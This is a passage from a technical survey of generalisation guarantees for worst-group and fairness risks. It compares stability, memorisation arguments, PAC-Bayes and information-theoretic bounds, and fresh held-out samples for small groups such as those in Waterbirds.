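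Stability gives tighter generalisation bounds for group problems than for minimax problems in general. When the adversary chooses from a continuous set, the best known general argument gives a gap that scales with the square root of the parameter stability, so a stability of 0.01 gives a gap of order 0.1. With $K$ groups, the worst case is always one of $K$ fixed distributions, so it is enough to bound the gap on each one and add up the failure probabilities. The gap then stays of order 0.01, plus the usual sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

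These results require convex losses, a bounded parameter set and the same number of examples from each group. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training examples, so the last condition would mean discarding most of the data or accepting a bound for groups of that size.

### Gradient descent and long training

Neural networks usually train without a strong penalty, so any stability has to come from the algorithm. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for stochastic gradient descent. The idea is easiest to see for full gradient descent with fixed group weights. If the losses are convex and smooth, a small enough gradient step never moves two models further apart when both use the same data. Only the replaced example can separate them, by at most $2\eta Lq_i/n_i$ in a step of size $\eta$. After $T$ steps, no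 loss differs by more than

$$\frac{2L^2q_i\,\eta T}{n_i}.$$

This matches the bound for a penalty of strength $\mu=1/(\eta T)$, as expected from the similarity between early stopping and penalties. With $L=1$ and a weight of 25 per cent on a group of 56, the bound passes 1 at $\eta T=112$, or 1,120 steps of size 0.1. Networks often train for much longer. For non-convex losses, two models can also drift apart when they use the same data, so Hardt and colleagues have to assume step sizes that shrink as $1/t$.

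The bound is pessimistic for models that fit their data, because it assumes that every example keeps a large gradient. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) uses the fact that an example with a small loss also has a small gradient. For linear classifiers with logistic loss on data separable with margin $\gamma$, the paper proves a test loss bound that, up to logarithmic factors, is of order $1/(\gamma^2T)+1/(\gamma^2n)$ and does not worsen with longer training.

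Their result concerns the average loss, but the idea extends to groups with fixed weights. If all inputs have length at most 1, an example's gradient under logistic loss is never longer than its loss. Adding up the separation over all steps, and averaging over the examples in group $i$, gives

$$\mathbb E\big[R_i-\hat R_i\big]\le\frac{2\eta q_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\hat R_i(\theta_t),$$

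where $\theta_t$ is the model at the start of step $t$. Suppose the group's training loss in step $t$ is $1/t$. After a million steps of size 1, the bound for a group of 56 with a weight of 25 per cent is 0.13, where the previous one is about 8,900.

But the loss falls more slowly when the margin is small. If the loss starts at $\ln2$ and then falls as $100/t$, as expected for a margin of about 0.1, the new bound is about 9 for the group of 56 and 0.05 for a group of 10,000. The calculation also does not cover group DRO, whose weights depend on the data and so would differ between the two runs.

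Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, prove that a shallow network trained with logistic loss can reach a test loss of order $1/n$ after about $n$ steps, up to logarithms. Its width need only grow as a power of $\ln n$. The proof assumes that the network's gradients at its random starting point separate the data with a margin, which ties the result to networks whose features change little during training. The result covers the average loss over one population, not the loss of each group.

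Stability results for minimax training allow the weights to change but bound the wrong risk for this purpose. In *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026) study algorithms that take one descent step in the model's parameters and one ascent step in the adversary's variables. Their theory covers clipped gradients and gradients estimated from loss values alone. For smooth convex-concave problems, they prove an excess risk bound of order $1/\sqrt n$.

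Their risk measure takes the expectation over training runs before the maximum over groups. If half the runs produce group risks of $(0,1)$ and the other half produce $(1,0)$, each group's expected risk is 0.5 and so is the maximum, even though every trained model fails one group completely. Zeng and colleagues do not consider groups. One could write group DRO in their form by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, but this multiplies the loss and gradient for a waterbird on land by about 86.

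For non-convex models, the guarantees are weaker still. *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) defines stability through the gradient of the objective after maximisation, and bounds how close the model is to a stationary point on new data. This definition becomes less meaningful when the adversary's best response is not unique. In group DRO, this happens whenever two groups tie for the worst loss, which is common at the optimum. By comparison, *Towards Sharper Risk Bounds for Minimax Problems* (2024) cites a uniform-convergence bound for such gradients of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which again depends on the number of parameters, $d$.

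### Cases that appear only once

Even with a perfect stability theory for networks, a more basic difficulty would remain. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that high accuracy can require an algorithm to memorise individual examples. An algorithm memorises an example if including it in training greatly raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. By the equality at the start of this section, a group's expected generalisation gap under classification error is therefore the average amount of memorisation in that group.

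Feldman models the data as a mixture of many types, some of them very rare, such as an unusual bird species or an unusual form of a disease. If a type appears once in the training data, the model can learn its label only from that example. A model that fails to learn the label will be less accurate on every new case of that type.

In this example, a minority group has 1,000 training examples and a majority group has 19,000. In each group, half the population belongs to common types that any reasonable model gets right. The other half is spread evenly over 1,000 rare types, so each rare type makes up 1 in 2,000 of its group. The number of training examples of a rare type is approximately Poisson, with a mean of 0.5 in the minority and 9.5 in the majority. The table shows the share of each group's population that belongs to rare types in each category.

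| Rare types in the training data | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 30.3% | 0.004% |
| Seen once | 15.2% | 0.04% |
| Seen more than once | 4.5% | 49.96% |

Suppose a model always misclassifies types it has not learned. If it memorises single examples, it classifies 69.7 per cent of the minority correctly. If it learns a type only from two or more examples, minority accuracy falls to 54.5 per cent and majority accuracy falls by 0.04 points.

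A developer who chose the model with the smaller generalisation gap would choose the less accurate one. The memorising model makes no training errors on the minority and has a true error of 30.3 per cent there, so its gap is 30.3 points. The other model misclassifies the 30.3 per cent of the minority's training examples whose type appears only once, and its true error is 45.5 per cent, so its gap is 15.2 points.

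Strong uniform stability rules out memorisation of this kind. With $L=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and a weight of 25 per cent on the minority, one example can change any loss by at most 0.005. Moving a prediction from a margin of −1 to a margin of 1 changes the logistic loss by 1, so allowing that change would require a penalty 200 times weaker. Differential privacy has the same effect. If there are 100 possible labels and a model guesses an unseen type correctly 1 per cent of the time, training on one example of that type with a private algorithm at $\epsilon=1$ can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent, plus $\delta$.

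Memorising an example of a rare type is useful only if that type will appear again, so fitting an error or a type too rare to recur gains nothing. A single example isn't enough to tell which case applies. In Feldman's model, an accurate algorithm therefore has to fit many such examples, because some of them represent types that will return.

Experiments with private training are consistent with the argument. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. Their private gender classifier was much less accurate on photographs of black faces than of white faces, and the gap was larger than without privacy. These results do not prove that the loss of memorisation was the cause, because private training also limits the length of each example's gradient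 and adds noise, which slows learning on any group with few examples and high losses.

### Features that groups share

Feldman assumes that one type reveals nothing about another. If types share features, a model can classify a rare type correctly from what it learned on common ones. Suppose such features determine the label for 80 per cent of the rare types in the example, including types absent from the training data. The model that does not memorise then classifies 90.9 per cent of the minority correctly, and the memorising model 93.9 per cent. Stability now lowers minority accuracy by 3.0 points instead of 15.2. Shared features also raise accuracy far more than memorising did, because they help with types that have no training examples.

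Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, provide evidence for this reply. They took networks pre-trained on other data and fine-tuned them with differential privacy. On four datasets, two of them medical, accuracy was within a few percentage points of the best non-private results. The private medical classifiers also had no larger performance gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. Stable training therefore need not cause larger losses for small groups.

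The privacy guarantee in those experiments covers only the fine-tuning data. The network may have memorised rare cases during pre-training, which a stability bound for fine-tuning does not cover. Shared features can also be misleading. In the earlier example with 20 exceptions, a stable model that relies on the misleading feature will have a small generalisation gap on the exceptions because it gets them wrong in both the training and test data.

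## Bounds from information and from held-out data

A model that has taken little information from its training data can't overfit much, however many parameters it has. PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds quantify this, but for a group with 56 examples they are usually too large to be useful. A fresh sample from each group gives a simpler guarantee for any model, but it requires about a thousand new examples per group.

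### Distance from a starting distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to randomised models. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over models, the prior. Training turns it into another distribution $\rho$, the posterior, and each prediction uses a model drawn from $\rho$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution:

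$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\Big].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are equal. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[R_i(\theta)-\hat R_i(\theta)\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_i}/\delta)}{2n_i}} .$$

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, for which the average of $e^{2n_i(R_i-\hat R_i)^2}$ over all possible samples is at most $2\sqrt{n_i}$. The prior does not depend on the sample, so averaging over $\pi$ preserves this limit. By Markov's inequality, the average over $\pi$ on the actual sample is then at most $2\sqrt{n_i}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last step moves from $\pi$ to $\rho$ using the fact that, for any function $g$, the average of $g$ under $\rho$ is at most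 $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^g$ under $\pi$. Setting $g=2n_i(R_i-\hat R_i)^2$ gives the bound.

If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. Moving the centre by 1 with $\sigma=0.1$ gives a divergence of 50. The number of parameters $d$ does not appear in this formula, but it can still affect the divergence through $\sigma$. The noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 500 for 25 million parameters at $\sigma=0.1$. A network that can't tolerate that much noise needs a smaller $\sigma$, which increases the divergence.

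The next table gives the bound for four groups at once, with $\delta=0.05$. It includes a sharper version for posteriors that make no training errors in the group. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) use this version in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* and credit it to Seeger and Maurer.

| Divergence | Group of 10,000 | Same, no training errors | Group of 56 | Same, no training errors |
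|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

All groups share one posterior and one prior, so they share one divergence. Fitting the large groups may account for most of that divergence, but the small group's bound divides all of it by 56, the number of examples in the group. A separate prior for each group avoids this. The prior for group $i$ must not depend on group $i$'s own examples, so the developer can centre it on a model trained on the other groups. With convex 1-Lipschitz losses, a penalty of strength 0.1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the small group's divergence is then at most 0.7 at its ERM weight of 1.2 per cent, and its bound is 0.26. Raising the weight to 25 per cent to protect the group in training again weakens its guarantee, because the divergence can reach about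 310 and the bound 1.7.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomised network, but most developers want to deploy a single one. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, in the construction where uniform convergence fails, two standard ways of converting these bounds to a single network give nearly vacuous results. Their proof does not cover the bound for the randomised network.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for group objectives

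Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, bound a family of objectives between the average and the maximum. An adversary chooses the group weights, but no weight may exceed the group's reference weight $w_i$ divided by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the objective is the average under the reference weights, and for small enough $\alpha$ it is the worst-group risk. Let $R_\alpha$ be its true value and $\hat R_\alpha$ its training value. For a single network $\theta$ drawn from the posterior, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

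$$R_\alpha(\theta)\ \le\ \hat R_\alpha(\theta)+\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,\frac{\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}+\ln\frac{2K\sqrt{n_i}}\delta}{2\alpha n_i}} .$$

If the reference weights are the groups' shares of the data, the square-root term is of order $\sqrt{K/(\alpha n)}$. With the Waterbirds group sizes and a posterior close to the prior, it is about 0.08 at $\alpha=0.5$. But at that $\alpha$ the adversary can put at most 2.3 per cent of the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land, so the bound gives them almost no protection. Letting the adversary put all the weight on them requires $\alpha\approx0.012$, which raises the term to about 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the single-group bound in the table.

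Atbir and colleagues tested the theorem on 19 datasets, treating classes as groups. On the four most imbalanced datasets, they compared it with two bounds that treat each example as its own group. The class-based bound was the smallest at $\alpha=0.01$, 0.1 and 0.3, and training with it gave the best F-scores, which combine precision and recall. However, the other two bounds concern a stricter objective, since an adversary can do more damage by reweighting single examples than whole classes. The bound is a poor guide for choosing $\alpha$, because the tightest bounds always came at 0.9, the largest value tested, but the best F-score came at a different value in 68 of 76 comparisons.

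These certificates are close to ordinary held-out tests. Atbir and colleagues trained the prior on half of the training data and used the other half to choose among 60 candidate priors, train the posterior and compute the bound. The posterior's learning rate was $10^{-8}$, so training it hardly changed the network. On a dataset of oil spills, the second half has only about 15 examples from the rare class. Allowing full weight on that class adds about 0.84 to the bound, even if the posterior is identical to the prior.

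In one of their simulations, one class stayed at 50 examples while the other grew, and the bound still approached the training risk. This is expected when the reference weights are the class shares, because the largest weight the small class can receive also shrinks towards zero.

Bastian and colleagues bound the difference between two groups' risks, which requires an upper limit on one group's risk and a lower limit on the other's. They train each model by minimising the bound, so training also produces a guarantee for that model. Their models are weighted votes of simple rules that each compare one feature with a threshold. On the Adult income data, a deterministic vote had a demographic-parity gap between men and women of 3.75 percentage points on test data, and the bound was 5.33 points.

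The bound was much looser for equal opportunity, which compares how often the model recognises high earners in each group. The test gap was 1.75 points and the bound was 10.95. The number of high-earning women determines this bound, and the training data include only about 1,400 of them, out of about 13,000 women. A model with a tight fairness bound can also be inaccurate. The randomised vote with the best demographic-parity bound had an error of 42.6 per cent, whereas always predicting a low income would be wrong for only 24 per cent of people.

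### What the model reveals about its data

PAC-Bayes depends on the developer's choice of prior. Information-theoretic bounds replace the divergence with the mutual information $I(\theta;S_i)$, which measures how much the trained parameters reveal about group $i$'s training examples $S_i$. This equals the average divergence when the prior is the average of the posteriors over all samples the group could have produced. For losses between 0 and 1, a 2017 result of Xu and Raginsky, applied to one group, gives

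$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[R_i(\theta)-\hat R_i(\theta)\big]\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;S_i)}{2n_i}} .$$

This bound is below 0.05 only if the model contains less than 50 nats of information about a group of 10,000 examples, or less than 0.28 nats (0.4 bits) about a group of 56. Memorising even one random binary label takes one bit. If a model memorises a random label for every example, its expected gap is 0.5 and the bound is at least 0.59.

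Privacy limits the information before training starts. An $\epsilon$-private algorithm with $\delta=0$ reveals at most $n_i\epsilon^2/2$ nats about group $i$, so its expected gap is at most $\epsilon/2$ for groups of any size. Without added noise, the information can be infinite, because a list of real numbers can encode an entire dataset.

Steinke and Zakynthinou removed this problem in 2020 by drawing the examples in pairs and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into training. They then measure how much information the model contains about the coin tosses, which is at most one bit per pair. Measuring this information through the model's losses instead of its parameters can lower it but not raise it.

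This version distinguishes the aligned group from the misled group in the earlier linear example. In the aligned group, the model almost always classifies both members of a pair correctly, so its errors reveal almost nothing about the coin. In the misled group, it classifies the training example correctly and the other one incorrectly, so its errors reveal nearly every toss. But the method also needs fresh data, because it uses the losses on the unused member of each pair.

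### Fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, apply these tools to the difference between a model's unfairness on new data and on its training data, for both demographic parity and equalised odds. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, ordinary training and three fairness penalties all produced models that were less fair on new data than on their training data, especially with few training examples. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties reduced the difference slightly, while others made it up to twice as large.

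For demographic parity with two groups of fixed sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, the simplest form of their bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac n2}\,\Big(\frac1{n_0+2}+\frac1{n_1+2}\Big)\sqrt{I(\theta;V)},$$

where $V$ contains the training inputs and group memberships. The labels are absent because demographic parity depends only on predictions. With 1,000 examples, the factor in front of $\sqrt I$ is 0.09 for two equal groups and 0.45 for groups of 950 and 50.

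The formula overstates the effect of imbalance. Raising the larger group from 950 to 9,950 examples increases the factor from 0.45 to 1.37, although more data from one group should not make the other group's average less certain. This happens because the proof treats every example as if it could affect the result as much as one from the small group. With fixed group sizes, counting each group's examples separately gives the factor $\sqrt{(1/n_0+1/n_1)/2}$, which is 0.10 in both cases.

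For equalised odds, the bound depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label. In the Adult data, high-earning women make up about 3.6 per cent of the total, so a large dataset can still give a loose bound.

Laakom and colleagues compared versions of the bound based on coin tosses and losses with the observed differences on COMPAS and Adult. In their plots, the bounds follow the observed values much more closely than bounds based on parameter counts do, and on COMPAS the relationship is strongly linear. Computing them takes many training runs, 1,050 for each plotted point. The bound describes the average over those runs and doesn't certify any single resulting model.

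Laakom and colleagues also propose drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples and gender as the attribute, this cut the test disparity from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for the third. They take these results as support for the theory, but the evidence is indirect, because balanced batches leave $n_0$ and $n_1$ unchanged and the figures measure disparity on new data, not the difference in disparity between new and training data.

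### A fresh sample for each group

The simplest certificate ignores how the model came about. The developer sets aside examples from each group, trains without them, and counts the finished model's errors on them. The model did not depend on these examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it did to a single centre of a cover, with no union over a model class. For $K$ groups with $n$ fresh examples each, the chance that any measured error rate is off by more than $t$ is at most $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

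$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

To estimate four group error rates within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs $\ln(160)/0.005$, or about 1,015 fresh examples per group, whether the model has 10 parameters or 25 million. Increasing the number of groups to 100 raises the requirement only to about 1,660 examples per group. Narrowing the margin to 1 point for four groups raises it to about 25,400.

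With 56 fresh examples per group, the margin is 21 points, so a measured error of 10 per cent is compatible with a true error of up to 31 per cent. But Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. If the model makes no errors on the 56 examples, an exact calculation gives a true error below 7.5 per cent, at the confidence level needed for four groups.

Like any bound on the worst-group risk, the certificate remains valid if the groups' proportions change, but a change in the distribution of data within a group requires a new sample.

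### What fresh data cost

The group that most needs a certificate also has the least data to hold out. If a developer holds out half of the group's 56 examples, training loses half of its information about the group, and the margin on the 28 held-out examples is still 30 points. Collecting 1,015 new examples of the group by random sampling would take about 87,000 examples in total, because the group makes up 1.2 per cent of the population. Recruiting directly from the group, where possible, would take far fewer.

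Developers also need a larger held-out sample if they reuse it. If they fix 100 candidate models in advance and pick the best on the held-out data, the certificate must cover all 100, which raises the requirement from 1,015 to about 1,940 examples per group. Adaptive reuse requires even more data. Suppose a developer makes 100 successive changes, each time learning only whether the last one helped. There are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of answers and as many possible final models, so the same guarantee requires about 14,900 examples per group. Tuning a penalty, a stopping time or a group adjustment on validation data is reuse of this kind. If developers keep a second sample untouched until the final model is chosen, 1,015 examples per group in that sample are enough.

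Overlapping groups increase the total number of examples needed more than the number needed per group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups if each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Covering all of them takes about 2,940 examples per subgroup. One person counts towards many subgroups, but the 1,024 most specific ones don't overlap, so getting enough examples for each still takes about 3 million in total.

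Unlabelled groups get only indirect protection. If a tested group has an error of at most 5 per cent, an unlabelled subgroup that makes up a tenth of it could have an error of 50 per cent. In general, the subgroup's error is at most the tested group's error divided by the subgroup's share of that group, a bound that becomes useless for small subgroups.

### What each tool can certify

A developer may want a guarantee for one finished model, a guarantee for a training algorithm before running it, or an explanation of why a model generalises.

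| Tool | Finished model | Algorithm in advance | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | Yes, if the class is small enough for every group | Yes, under the same condition | No model in the class can overfit much |
| Stability | Yes, if the algorithm has a high-probability bound | Yes, for convex losses with a strong penalty | No single example has much influence |
| PAC-Bayes | Yes, usually for a randomised model | Only with a limit on the divergence | Training stayed close to the prior |
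| Information bounds | No, only an average over training runs | Yes, with a limit on the information | The model reveals little about its data |
| Held-out sample | Yes, for any model | No | None |

A held-out sample would quickly show that the model works for the aligned group and fails for the misled one. It wouldn't show that the model had memorised noise, or whether retraining on new data would fix the problem. That may not matter when deciding whether to deploy one particular network. A developer who retrains every month needs to test each new model, but twelve models can share one sample of about 1,510 examples per group, provided that no test result influences later training.
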